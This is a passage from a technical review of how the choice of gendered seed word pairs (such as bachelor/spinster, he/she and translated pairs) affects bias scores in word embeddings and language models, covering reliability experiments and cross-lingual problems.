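A gap this large is a concern for anyone planning to use the longer list. Many of its words are rare, so their vectors are learned from little data. Others, such as "actor", "hosts" and "governors", are common but not particularly male, so there is no reason to expect them to rank near the male end of the axis. Some do not refer to people at all.

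Bachelor/spinster can't be responsible for much of the gap, since it is one pair among more than two hundred. The comparison also gives the shorter list an advantage, because the score isn't adjusted for length. In a list with eight words on each side, each word supplies an eighth of its side's average, so the axis is bound to point partly towards that word. In the longer list, each word supplies about half a percent. A fairer test would compare the kinship words with random groups of eight pairs from the longer list.

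A high coherence score is weak evidence that a list's word pairs differ only in gender. The career and family words from WEAT scored 0.933, more than the kinship list, although "salary" and "wedding" differ in more than one respect. Two sets that a program generated at random from *New York Times* articles, one containing "similarities" and "parallels" and the other containing "murder" and "felony", scored 1.000 after rounding. The score measures how far apart two sets are, whatever the reason, so a list could score very high even if every female word in it also suggested old age and bad temper.

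The score may favour poor matches. Antoniak and Mimno found that an axis accounted for less of the variation among the difference vectors when the two seed sets were similar (a correlation of −0.67 across the generated sets). But equivalent words should be similar, because they differ only in gender. Replacing "man" and "woman" with words that also differ in age or rank could make the two sets less similar and raise their coherence. A high score therefore does not show that a list's pairs are equivalent, though a low score is a good reason to inspect the list.

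### Different words for women, different results

To show how word choice can affect a finding, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on 197,000 Goodreads reviews of romances and 136,000 of history books and biographies. They then measured how close each of six sets of female words from published papers was to the average of WEAT's unpleasant words.

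The six sets gave widely varying results for the history and biography reviews but similar results for the romance reviews. The two genres showed no significant difference with some sets and a large difference with others. The researchers found similar variation in the Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues used.

One set consists mainly of pronouns and basic words such as "woman" and "girl", while another, from the test material of Zhao and colleagues, includes "nun", "widow", "witch", "governess" and "coquette". History books discuss widows and witches in connection with death and persecution, so those words could easily lie closer to "murder" and "grief" even if no reviewer was hostile to women. This is only a plausible explanation, since Antoniak and Mimno did not test the words one at a time.

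One of the six sets is a weaker example than the rest because it contains jobs that people associate with women, such as "nanny" and "librarians". Few researchers would use it to represent women in general. The other five consist of words for women, and a researcher could defend using any of them.

### Shuffling the pairs

Antoniak and Mimno also rearranged the words in Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs so that each pair still had a male and a female word, but the two were no longer counterparts. One arrangement included woman/son, gal/father, daughter/himself and mother/his.

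With the original pairs, principal component analysis of the *New York Times* embeddings produced one dominant axis. The words nearest one end were "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant", and those nearest the other were "his", "himself", "Syndergaard" (a baseball player), "baseball" and "pitching". The axis thus reflected the newspaper's sports coverage as well as gender, even though the pairs were well matched.

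After shuffling, no single axis dominated. "Son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were all near one end, and "male" was near the other. This makes sense because a pair such as gal/father also contrasts a family member with someone who need not be one. The test is good evidence that mismatches in meaning can make a gender axis less clear, but it is an extreme case, since no published list pairs "gal" with "father".

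For words about social class, the same test surprisingly found that matching "richest" with "poorest" and "affluent" with "impoverished" gave an axis that explained less of the variation than a random arrangement did. Shuffling Chinese and Hispanic surnames, which have no natural counterparts, made no significant difference. The presence or absence of a dominant axis therefore does not prove whether the pairs are well matched.

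### The "Badder Seeds" reproduction

Four researchers at the University of Amsterdam, van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, then repeated the work. They had to write all the code themselves because Antoniak and Mimno had published their word sets but not their programs. The original paper had criticized other people's work for incomplete documentation, but its own description also had gaps, which the four researchers filled through a long email correspondence with Antoniak.

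Most of the results held up. Different sets of female words again gave very different scores for unpleasantness, and shuffling the gendered pairs again made the axis less clear. In the new version, "his" and "himself" were near one end of the axis and "mother", "husband" and "boyfriend" were near the other.

Van der Togt and colleagues counted 228,318 different words in the Wikipedia articles, while the original paper reports 546,828, and they point out that their figure is much closer to the official one. They also extended the analysis of similar seed sets to all four collections of text. In the *New York Times* and Wikipedia embeddings, an axis explained less when the two sets were alike, as expected. In the two collections of book reviews, this pattern was nearly absent or slightly reversed. The link between similarity and low coherence appeared in all four collections.

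The kinship list scored 0.968 for coherence in the reproduction and 0.909 in the original, but the two scores do not conflict because the first comes from newspaper articles and the second from Wikipedia. In the same newspaper articles, the first names from the original WEAT career test scored only 0.093. First names in a newspaper belong to particular politicians and athletes, so they can be a poor way to represent men and women in general, even though they have no definitions that could differ within a pair.

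The reproduction makes the general warning about word lists more credible, but neither team set out to test whether paired words are equivalent in meaning. Van der Togt and colleagues think a sound and systematic method for justifying a choice of seed words "is still in its infancy".

### The 2018 list under review

In December 2025, Görge and colleagues examined the list from Zhao and colleagues pair by pair. They chose it because it was long, contained some of the common shorter lists in full and was popular with other researchers. They cite Antoniak and Mimno on the dangers of poor word lists, and drew up six criteria partly in response. Each word should:

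- refer directly to a group or to a member of it
- be spelled correctly
- belong to only one category, so that it is unambiguous
- be free of stereotyped associations, such as "nurse" for women
- be simple, unlike "male developer"
- not be a personal name

One member of the team applied these criteria and kept 171 of the 222 pairs. The appendix lists the remaining pairs. Bachelor/spinster and bachelor/maiden were removed, but bloke/wench remains, in both singular and plural.

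"Bloke" is a casual British word for a man. "Wench" is an old word for a girl or a servant, often with a sexual suggestion, and hardly anyone now uses it as the counterpart of "bloke". The two match at least as poorly as "bachelor" and "spinster". Görge and colleagues give no reasons for individual pairs, so it is unclear why they removed bachelor/spinster and kept bloke/wench. Ambiguity may be the reason, since "bachelor" is also a university degree, but "master" is too, and they kept master/mistress.

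None of the six criteria requires a pair to match in connotation, though the fourth comes closest. A strict reader might use it to reject both "spinster" and "wench", but Görge and colleagues illustrate it with jobs and character traits, not insults. "Governess" and "governor" could each meet all six criteria and still name different jobs. A criterion for equivalence would have to apply to the pair rather than to each word separately, perhaps by requiring that both words fit the same sentences.

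The team also built a new list. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, for 300 words for each sex and repeated the request 15 times, which produced 1,154 different female words and 1,358 male ones. They merged the pairs with the most frequent male words and those with the most frequent female words into a list of 324 pairs. Human reviewers cut these to 142. They removed manager/manageress, for example, because "manager" is ambiguous and "manageress" is archaic.

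The table shows what happened to some of the doubtful pairs.

| Pair in the 2018 list | Among the 171 kept | In the new list of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| bachelor/spinster | No | No |
| stud/minx | No | No |
| bull/cow | No | No |
| bloke/wench | Yes | No |
| dude/chick | Yes | No |
| governors/governesses | Yes | No |
| tailor/seamstress | Yes | No |
| priest/nun | Yes | No |
| actor/actress | Yes | Yes |
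| wizard/witch | Yes | Yes |

The new list is clearly better. It pairs "nun" with "monk" and "friar" instead of "priest", and restores the missing letter in "goddesses". Some of the improvement may come from favouring common words, since many of the worst pairs in the old list contain a rare one. The new list still has problems. It drops "manager" as ambiguous but keeps "actor", though both words apply to women as well as men. It also pairs "pageboy" with "maid". The printed list gives bride and groom in both orders, although the male word comes first in every other pair, so a program that relied on the order would count some brides as men.

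A single annotator reviewed all the lists, so there is no way to measure how often two annotators would agree. This matters most for borderline questions, such as whether a word is insulting. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that more advice from linguists would improve their validation.

Mismatches such as bloke/wench do little harm when the team counts mentions of men and women, but they would matter more if someone used the list to build a gender axis.

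### Finding gendered words with a dictionary

In *Inferring Gender*, Bartl and Leavy (2022) tried to avoid hand-made lists altogether. They argue that such lists go out of date and depend on their compilers' judgement. Their program uses dictionaries to find a word's lexical gender, which is gender that is part of the word's definition.

The program looks up each word in WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com. In each dictionary, it reads up to the first 20 words of the first four definitions and counts terms from five pairs: woman/man, female/male, wife/husband, daughter/son and mother/father. It labels the word feminine if more of the terms are feminine, masculine if more are masculine, and neutral if the counts are tied or no terms appear. Merriam-Webster's definition of a nun, "a woman belonging to a religious order", for example, has one feminine term and no masculine ones. The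 program then combines the labels from the three dictionaries by vote. It doesn't look up words ending in "-man", "-woman", "-boy" or "-girl", because some definitions of words like "businessman" refer only to a person.

The program correctly labelled 87% of the words on a hand-made list of 134. Bartl and Leavy had used the same words to choose its settings, which tends to inflate accuracy, but it also correctly labelled 84% of 515 nouns from Wikipedia. Team members had labelled those nouns by hand, with high agreement (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect). At least one of the three dictionaries had already marked each noun as gendered, so the 84% figure doesn't measure how many gendered words all three missed.

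The mistakes come from how dictionaries define the words. WordNet describes a widow as a woman whose husband is dead, and the gendered terms "woman" and "husband" cancel out. "Pope" can come out as neutral because a definition may not mention that popes are men. "Nurse" and "soprano" came out as feminine because their definitions mentioned women, and "crew" came out as masculine because one definition described a rowing team as men.

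The method is useful for finding gendered words but mostly fails to find mismatched pairs, because it examines one word at a time and has only three labels to choose from. If it labels "bachelor" masculine and "spinster" feminine, both labels are correct, and the pair looks ideal. Bartl and Leavy's own list of correct answers includes bachelor/spinster, with "single person" as the neutral form. It also includes swain/nymph, although a swain is a young country man or a suitor and a nymph is a nature spirit.

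The method can detect one kind of mismatch, in which only one word of the pair is gendered. If a program labels "actress" feminine and "actor" neutral, a researcher can remove the pair. Bartl and Leavy left actor/actress off their list for this reason, though they made that decision by hand. The check would also wrongly reject some pairs. Landlord/landlady is a fairly good match, but a program can label "landlord" neutral because people once used the word for owners of either sex.

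Dictionaries contain more evidence than the program uses. An entry for "spinster" may describe a woman past the usual age for marrying, and many dictionaries label words as derogatory or old-fashioned. A program that ignored the gendered terms and compared the rest of each pair's entries could flag bachelor/spinster and bloke/wench. It would still miss mother-in-law/father-in-law, because those words differ only in how people use them.

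## Experiments that change the pairs and measure again

The direct way to find out how much a badly matched pair changes a bias score is to replace it with another gendered pair, keep everything else the same, and measure again. A careful reader can spot such a pair in a list, but can't tell by reading how large its effect would be.

### Ten pairs and 320 professions

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues took the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used to build their gender axis and scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each pair separately.

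They compared four measures: direct bias, the WEAT association, RIPA and the Neighbourhood Bias Metric. The last takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours from a list of 26,145 neutral words and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female. With a single pair, direct bias and the WEAT association give the same score, so the four measures produced three sets of results.

The researchers first asked whether the pairs agreed on which professions leaned male and which leaned female. They treated each pair as if it were a person labelling the professions, and calculated kappa, a standard measure of agreement between labellers:

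κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two pairs each label half the professions female. They would then agree on 50% of professions by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

They also checked how often changing the pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation, which they estimated from the scores of 48,088 common words.

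| Measure | Agreement on direction (kappa) | Changes of pair that moved a score by more than one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bias and WEAT association | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood Bias Metric | 0.29 | 71% |

If chance agreement is about 50%, a kappa of 0.45 means that two pairs typically agree on a little over 70% of professions. About a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs under direct bias or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbourhood measure. It was therefore not unusual for a profession to change direction with the pair, as "surgeon" does when it leans male with he/she and female with man/woman.

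The last column probably makes the pairs look worse than they are. If two pairs had nothing in common and their scores were drawn at random from the same bell curve, the scores would differ by more than one standard deviation only 48% of the time. The figures are probably higher than that because the standard deviation comes from the general vocabulary. Job titles refer to people and probably have more extreme scores than words like "table", so a change of one standard deviation is less remarkable for them.

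Simple geometry accounts for much of the disagreement over direction. The difference vectors of the ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. That is very similar for this embedding, where the average for random words is 0. But if word vectors pointed equally in all directions, two axes 60 degrees apart would still give opposite leanings for a third of the words. The ten pairs disagreed slightly less often than that. Two reasonable pairs can therefore disagree about many words, especially words that lean only weakly.

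Zhang and colleagues also replaced man/woman with king/queen, two pairs that Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected to give nearly the same RIPA scores. The change reversed the direction of bias for 91 professions, or 28%. The choice of formula mattered less, since direct bias and RIPA agreed closely on direction when calculated with the same pair (kappa of 0.83).

### Capital letters, traits and animals

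In a second test, the researchers capitalised the pairs, so that he/she became He/She, and scored the professions again. They then tried two groups of words with an expected gender. One was 58 words for personality traits, based on a 1974 psychological questionnaire about traits that people thought desirable in men, such as "assertive", or in women, such as "compassionate". The other was 13 pairs of animal names, such as rooster and hen. The table gives the kappa for each pair under direct bias.

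| Pair | Agreement with its capitalised form | Traits | Animal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| he/she | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| his/her | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| man/woman | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| John/Mary | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| himself/herself | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| son/daughter | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| father/mother | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| guy/gal | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| boy/girl | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
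| male/female | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

This embedding has a separate vector for each spelling of a word, although capitalising a word does not change its meaning. Capitalised words come more often from headlines, names and the beginnings of sentences. "Guy" is also a man's first name, which may be why guy/gal and Guy/Gal hardly agreed. The low figure for son/daughter is harder to explain.

The results also depended on whether the profession was singular or plural. With the pair he/she, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female under the direct bias measure. Across 230 professions, the average agreement between singular and plural forms was between 0.46 and 0.56, depending on the measure.

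No pair did best on everything. On the animal names, five of the pairs reached a kappa of 0.54, which means 20 correct out of 26. Male/female got only 14 right, although those are the words people use for the sex of an animal. Some of the errors come from names such as "lion", which can mean a male or any member of the species.

Father/mother did best on the traits, perhaps because "mother" suggests care and the feminine traits include "affectionate", "gentle" and "tender". If so, the pair produced the expected answers partly because of a connotation. Guy/gal came second despite being the most casual pair in the list. A pair can therefore do well on a test of stereotypes even if its words are not semantically equivalent.

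The poor results on traits do not prove that the pairs miss stereotypes in general, because the same pairs did well in the 2016 test on stereotyped words such as "sewing" and "football". The 1974 stereotypes about personality may be less common in news articles than stereotypes about activities.

### The homemaker analogy

Zhang and colleagues also re-examined the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The vectors for "man" and "woman" are very similar, with a cosine of 0.77, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. Subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" therefore gives a result still close to "computer programmer". The usual method excludes words in the question, so the program returns a nearby word instead. "Homemaker" is fairly close, with a cosine of 0.50.

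The same calculation gives "apples" as the answer to "man is to apple as woman is to what?", although the difference between "apple" and "apples" has nothing to do with gender. The researchers tried it on 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as apple/apples. The calculation returned the second word of the pair 22% of the time, and 76% of the time when that word was a plural.

This is a good argument against treating an analogy as proof of bias, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of "homemaker". Similarity explains why the answer was close to "computer programmer", but not why the program returned "homemaker" rather than another nearby term. The small difference between "man" and "woman" may explain that. Zhang and colleagues think "homemaker" and "computer programmer" are close because of noise, since neither term is common in the embedding.

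### Reliability tests from psychology

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested 23 gendered pairs using the methods psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. The pairs included the ten from 2016 and others such as uncle/aunt and nephew/niece. They trained word2vec and GloVe embeddings on two Reddit forums and a collection of Wikipedia articles, repeating each combination of method and text source 32 times with a different random starting point. They used the same measures as Zhang and colleagues.

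They tested three kinds of consistency:

- **Across repeated training.** Most pairs and most scored words had a reliability above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rare words were more often unstable. Singular pairs such as boy/girl were steadier than plurals such as boys/girls.
- **Across formulas.** Agreement was generally low. The scores were still strongly correlated (between 0.84 and 0.92), so part of the disagreement may come from differences in scale.
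- **Across gendered pairs.** Agreement was mostly acceptable, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7.

The last result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that changing the pair often changed the answer. The explanation is probably in how alpha works. If the scores from each pair have a similar spread, it is approximately:

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here k is the number of pairs and r is the average correlation between their scores. Alpha describes the whole set of pairs and rises as the set gets longer. With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough for alpha to reach 0.7. An average cosine of 0.5 between difference vectors would produce a correlation of roughly 0.5, which gives an alpha of 0.96. A long list can therefore give a consistent average even when its pairs often disagree with each other.

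Alpha also doesn't depend on the zero point. If one pair moves every profession the same distance towards "male", the correlations stay the same, but some professions switch from the female side of zero to the male side. Zhang and colleagues counted those changes.

Both studies found that a score depends on technical choices as well as on the text, and that the neighbourhood measure and RIPA are not interchangeable. Du and colleagues also found that the training method accounted for 43% of the variation in how well the formulas agreed, compared with 3% for the choice of text.

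Neither study included a pair like bachelor/spinster. All of their pairs are ordinary words for people or relatives, pronouns, or first names, so the studies show how much results differ even between pairs that are supposed to differ only in gender. Du and colleagues also point out that they tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether the scores measure what they are meant to.

Both experiments used static embeddings, so their figures do not apply to current language models.

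### Checks on newer models

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) reports a similar check on masked language models, which predict a missing word in a sentence. It compared results from 94 gendered pairs with results from seven common ones from the same list, such as son/daughter and boy/girl. With the shorter list, the scores fell and a couple of results lost statistical significance, but the effect sizes stayed the same or rose slightly. Some loss of significance is normal with fewer words, so the choice of pairs made little difference here.

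The choice of sentence templates mattered much more than the choice of pairs. In BERT-large, the score for empathy was 2.49 with one set of templates and 0.07 with another. A researcher who used only the second set would have found no bias, however carefully they had picked the gendered pairs.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues, who studied how models represent images of workers, list two alternatives to their main set of 42 gendered words. One has 28 matched pairs of basic words, and the other has about a hundred first names for each sex. They say they repeated the analysis with these lists but don't give the results, so readers can't tell whether the florist or hairdresser still leaned female.

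They also randomly reassigned the "male" and "female" labels in their word list, and 98% of the signal disappeared. This shows that the labels matter, but not that the words differ only in gender, because shuffling would also break up a difference in age or tone between the two groups. In a stronger check that used no word list, they trained a classifier on images of people whose sex was visible and applied it to the ambiguous images. Its results correlated moderately (0.52) with the word-based scores.

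Short word lists are still common. *Guilt by Association* (2026) uses WEAT-style association scores with five female words (she, her, female, woman and girl) and five male ones (he, his, male, man and boy). It counts any nonzero difference as a lean, and the smallest in each direction was only 0.003. A different choice of words could easily reverse a result that small.

### Is connotation the cause?

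When Zhang and colleagues changed the pair, they changed several things at once. They suggest that connotation is one reason for the disagreement, since guy/gal is more casual than he/she, but they did not test this. Word frequency is another obvious possible explanation. In Valentini and colleagues' counts from the English Wikipedia, "he" is much more common than "she", whereas "female" is about 1.6 times as common as "male". Replacing he/she with male/female therefore reverses the frequency imbalance and also changes the tone and grammar.

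There is direct evidence that frequency alone can move scores. In the experiment that made "he" rarer in Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues scored 4,384 words, and the effect depended on the type of embedding:

- In GloVe, common words moved towards the more common pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one.
- In word2vec, the change mainly affected very common words.
- In FastText, a method that also uses parts of words, every group of words leaned female on average once "he" was rare enough.

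They found similar effects with african/european and rich/poor, so the cause is not specific to gendered words. They also trained embeddings on randomly shuffled text with 78 combinations of settings, and the similarity between two words depended on their frequencies under every combination.

The shape of the embedding can change a score even when the words and the text stay the same. Ono and colleagues ran the standard WEAT comparison of mathematics and arts words on GPT-2 before and after spreading out its vectors. The effect size went from −0.58 to 0.69, reversing the direction of the association.

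To isolate connotation, a researcher would have to vary it while holding frequency and word sense fixed. No published experiment seems to do this, although the training would take only hours. One way would be to replace every "woman" in the training text with one of two invented spellings, using the first in unpleasant contexts and the second in neutral ones. If both spellings were equally common, any difference between their scores would come from the contexts.

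The current evidence against bachelor/spinster comes from the algebra of the measures and the adjectives that appear near the two words. This evidence makes it very likely that connotation affects the scores, but nobody has measured how large the effect is compared with that of frequency.

Researchers can partly substitute for changing the pairs by adjusting statistically for how pleasant each scored word is. Guilbeault and Desikan, who found that more masculine words tend to be more abstract, adjusted for each word's pleasantness, frequency, number of meanings and several other properties. For single words, the average link between masculinity and concreteness was −0.085 before the adjustment and −0.099 after it. A difference in pleasantness between their male and female seed words is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. However, the link was weak even before the adjustment, and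 it did not appear in one of the 12 models.

### More pairs, pronouns only or resampling

The simplest way to make scores less dependent on one pair is to use more pairs, but the benefit soon levels off. If scores from different pairs have an average correlation of 0.5, ten pairs give an alpha of 0.91, and adding 13 more raises it only to 0.96. Adding many more after that usually means using rarer and worse-matched words, and adding pairs does not remove a mismatch that they all share.

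Another option is to use only pronouns. "He" and "she" have few extra senses and do not suggest a particular age or marital status. On the direct bias measure, the results for he/she were also closer to those for its capitalised form, He/She, than was the case for any other pair.

Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, gives a good reason to avoid family words in particular. In 6.7 million decisions by American state courts, "husband" was the word most typical of sentences about women, apart from female pronouns. A list that used "husband" as a male word would therefore include a word that often appears in discussions of women.

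Baker Gillis first scored a standard set of employment words with an older gender list that included many family words. The score leaned slightly away from women (−0.03), but with a subset of the words it leaned slightly the other way (0.013). Both scores are well within the standard deviation of 0.07, so the reversal means little. After dropping the family words and choosing new employment words, Baker Gillis found a much larger lean of −0.19. Baker Gillis also reports that the new lists passed the stability test from Zhang and colleagues.

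It is not clear how much of this improvement came from dropping the family words. Baker Gillis chose the new employment words from the 250 words most typical of sentences about men in the same court decisions. Words picked this way will almost certainly lean male, whichever gendered pair a researcher uses.

The pronouns "he" and "she" differ more in frequency than most other pairs, and writers have often used "he" for a person of either sex. There are also too few pronouns for much averaging. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing male and female words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the counts match. Either step would help with "he" and "she", but balancing every word in a longer list is difficult.

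Tests of large language models that use pronouns can also give unstable results. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that models chose more gender-neutral pronouns, and sometimes more female ones, when the prompt made it clear that it was testing for gender bias. The size of the change also depended on the scoring method. Counting the pronouns in a model's output exaggerated small shifts, because a slight change in probability can change which word the model chooses. Comparing the probabilities gave steadier results.

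A third option is to resample the list. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) does this for WEAT-style scores of words about home, work and politics. For each year, the researchers repeatedly drew random words from their gender and topic lists, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score, which gave a range instead of a single number.

Resampling can show whether one word has too much influence. If a list has eight female words including "spinster", about a third of the random draws will leave "spinster" out. A large difference between the scores with and without it would suggest that the result depends too much on that word. But resampling can only use words already on the list. If all the female words share an unwanted connotation, the scores may fall within a narrow range and still be wrong.

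Researchers can also publish the score from each pair alongside the average. This doesn't correct any problem with the pairs, but it takes almost no extra work and lets readers judge how robust a result is. For example, readers could see whether an average near zero for "surgeon" comes from every pair scoring near zero or from he/she and man/woman giving opposite scores.

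## The same pairs in other languages and periods

Almost all experiments on changing the pairs used modern English. Researchers who study other languages or older texts often start by translating an English list, and a pair that is well matched in English may not be well matched after translation.

### Four ways a pair can fail

Some languages have no equivalent for certain English gendered pairs. Finnish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so "He was timid" and "She was timid" become the same sentence. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) points out that a test can't compare how a model treats the two sentences once they are identical.

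A translation can also bring in a second meaning. German *sie* means "she", but also "they" and, with a capital letter, the polite "you". Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, translated the gendered words from Bolukbasi and colleagues into eight languages and asked three native speakers of each language to check the translations. The researchers left out *sie* because it was ambiguous.

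Grammatical gender causes a different problem. French *sa voiture* can mean "his car" or "her car", because *sa* agrees with the feminine noun *voiture*, not with the owner. The pair *son*/*sa* therefore does not distinguish male from female owners the way *his*/*her* does.

One word of a pair may be very rare in older texts. Alshahrani, Wali and colleagues (2022), in *Roadblocks in Gender Bias Measurement for Diachronic Corpora*, counted words in Arabic poetry from before Islam to the present. In the poems from before 1924, "king" appears 4,873 times and "queen" eight times. Their embeddings include every word that appears at least once, so the vector for "queen" in the Mamluk period (1250–1517) is based on a single use, compared with 945 for "king". The difference between the two vectors would mostly reflect the one line that contains "queen".

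Yu and colleagues tested how often translated lists miss gendered words by taking English sentences from TED talks that contained a gendered word and looking for its listed counterpart in the published translations. The counterpart appeared in 91.7% of the German sentences and 81.5% of the Spanish, but only 46.5% of the Indonesian, 36.6% of the Japanese and 19.0% of the Arabic. Indonesian translators often choose neutral words because gendered ones sound unnatural, and Japanese speakers often leave pronouns out. The Arabic figure is low partly because Arabic words take many forms and a list contains only some of them, so the other 81% of sentences had not necessarily lost their gender.

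### Seven pairs in nine languages

Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021), a team led by Jeanna Matthews at Clarkson University, looked for one list of gendered word pairs that would work in nine languages. For *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*, they trained word2vec on Wikipedia in Chinese, Spanish, English, Arabic, German, French, Farsi, Urdu and Wolof, a West African language. They dropped six of the ten pairs from 2016.

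| Pair dropped | Reason |
|---|---|
| he/she | Some languages, such as Farsi and Wolof, use one word for both; German *sie* is ambiguous |
| his/her | In some languages, such as French, the form depends on the thing owned |
| himself/herself | Several of the languages use one word for both |
| guy/gal | Wolof uses one word for both; Urdu and Arabic have no translation |
| male/female | In many languages the words can be nouns or adjectives |
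| John/Mary | Translated names are a poor substitute, and "typical" local names are hard to choose |

They kept man/woman, son/daughter, father/mother and boy/girl, and added king/queen, husband/wife and sir/madam. They considered brother/sister, but Chinese, Arabic and Wolof have different words for older and younger siblings.

On the English Wikipedia, the new pairs and a shorter list of 32 professions gave scores that did not differ significantly from those of the original lists. This is mildly reassuring about English averages, but it does not show that individual professions kept the same direction or that the translations are well matched.

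Some of the translated pairs are not equivalent to the English ones. The Arabic entry for "woman" is a plural, "the women", but the entry for "man" is singular. The Farsi entry for "wife", *hamsar*, means a spouse of either sex. The Farsi list also uses the same two words for daughter/son as for girl/boy, so one pair counts twice. In Wolof, the entry for "queen" is a phrase made from the words for "wife" and "king", and it gets no vector because the program gives vectors only to single words. Matthews, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Machine Learning Speaking My Language?*, an expanded report on the project, add that people spell the Wolof word for "father" as either *Bai* or *Baay*, which can split its uses between two vectors. The Wolof Wikipedia was already small, with only 1,422 articles.

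Chen and colleagues then scored the paired words themselves, which is a useful check because the right answers are obvious. "Husband" leaned female in all eight languages where it appeared, probably because writers tend to mention husbands when writing about women. "Wife" did not lean male in the same way. English "boy" was almost neutral, with a score of −0.002.

German *Junge* ("boy") leaned female. It is also a surname, and *junge* is an adjective, as in *junge Leute* ("young people"). German capitalises nouns, which would have helped to separate the noun from the adjective, but the software had converted everything to lower case.

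In Chinese, even "father" and "son" fell on the female side of the supposed gender axis. Principal component analysis had found no clearly dominant direction among the seven pairs, so the axis was probably measuring something other than gender. The Chinese language itself is unlikely to be the cause. Guilbeault and Desikan later averaged the differences from five Chinese pairs, using embeddings trained on web pages as well as Wikipedia. Their axis rated the male word as more male than the female word in all 18 of the other pairs they checked.

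### Jobs with two forms

Grammatical gender also affects the words researchers want to score. A German scientist is a *Wissenschaftler* or, if female, a *Wissenschaftlerin*. Chen and colleagues found that the male form leaned slightly male (−0.06) and the female form strongly female (0.32). *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes earlier work with the same asymmetry.

A simple average of the scores for the two forms is 0.13, which makes science look like a female occupation. But the male form is 24 times as common, and an average weighted by frequency is −0.04. Chen and colleagues recommend the weighted average because it made the results for gendered languages look more like those for English. That is a weak reason, since German speakers may not share English speakers' stereotypes. The weighted average also combines the contexts in which each form appears with how often writers use it,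 and these would be clearer as separate numbers.

Some job titles have the same form for men and women. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020), which used ten gendered pairs in each of four languages, puts such words on both its masculine and feminine lists. One example is Spanish *fiscal* ("prosecutor").

Gender bias is even harder to measure in nouns for objects. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that a noun's grammatical gender had a larger effect than stereotyped topics did. The word for "table" could therefore appear more feminine than the word for "nursery" simply because it takes a feminine article.

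*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) tested one remedy in Spanish and French. The method estimates one direction for grammatical gender and another for the gender of people, then subtracts from the second whatever the two share. Since words such as "mother" are also grammatically feminine, the subtraction could remove some of the gender that the researcher wants to measure. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) attempts to find a cleaner grammatical direction in newer models.

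### Old books and poems

In 2022, Alshahrani and colleagues at Clarkson studied 6,527 Arabic books and about 1.8 million lines of verse. They counted words and examined their nearest neighbours but did not calculate bias scores, so the study shows where errors could arise but not how large they would be.

Arabic writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, and programs often delete any that remain, so many different words look identical. The word for a female teacher is spelled the same as the word for a school, and the word for "female pilot" also means "airplane". The word for "female trader" can also describe news in circulation. In books from before 1900, none of this word's closest neighbours concerned trade, and in later books one did.

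Extra meanings were a bigger problem for female job words than for male ones. In Arabic, the ending that marks a woman often also marks a machine or a place. Because these extra meanings mainly affect the female words, averaging over more jobs would not remove their effect.

Father/mother is a good pair in English but unreliable in these Arabic books. Across all the books, the spelling for "mother" appears 458,890 times and the one for "father" 17,215 times. Spelling probably explains much of this 27-fold difference. Without vowel marks, *umm* ("mother") looks the same as *am* ("or"), while "father" changes its spelling when a name follows it. An axis built from this pair could partly contrast a conjunction with a noun.

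Chinese has a different problem, because the ordinary word for "woman" has changed. *Nǚzǐ* was common in ancient times but is less common in modern writing, which also uses *nǚrén* and *fùnǚ*. In a small collection of classics from 475 BC to 1992, the listed words for "boy" and "madam" did not appear.

A historian could use the same word throughout, but it might be rare or old-fashioned in some periods. Using each period's usual word avoids that, but then a difference in connotation between the words could look like a change in attitudes to women.

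### The Dutch pronouns

The best evidence on how much a translated pair can change a result comes from Guilbeault and Desikan's 2026 study of whether masculine words tend to be more abstract. They built each gender axis with this formula:

a = unit( (1/n) Σ [ û(mᵢ) − û(fᵢ) ] )

Here mᵢ and fᵢ are the male and female words of each pair, n is the number of pairs, and both û and "unit" mean scaling a vector to length 1.

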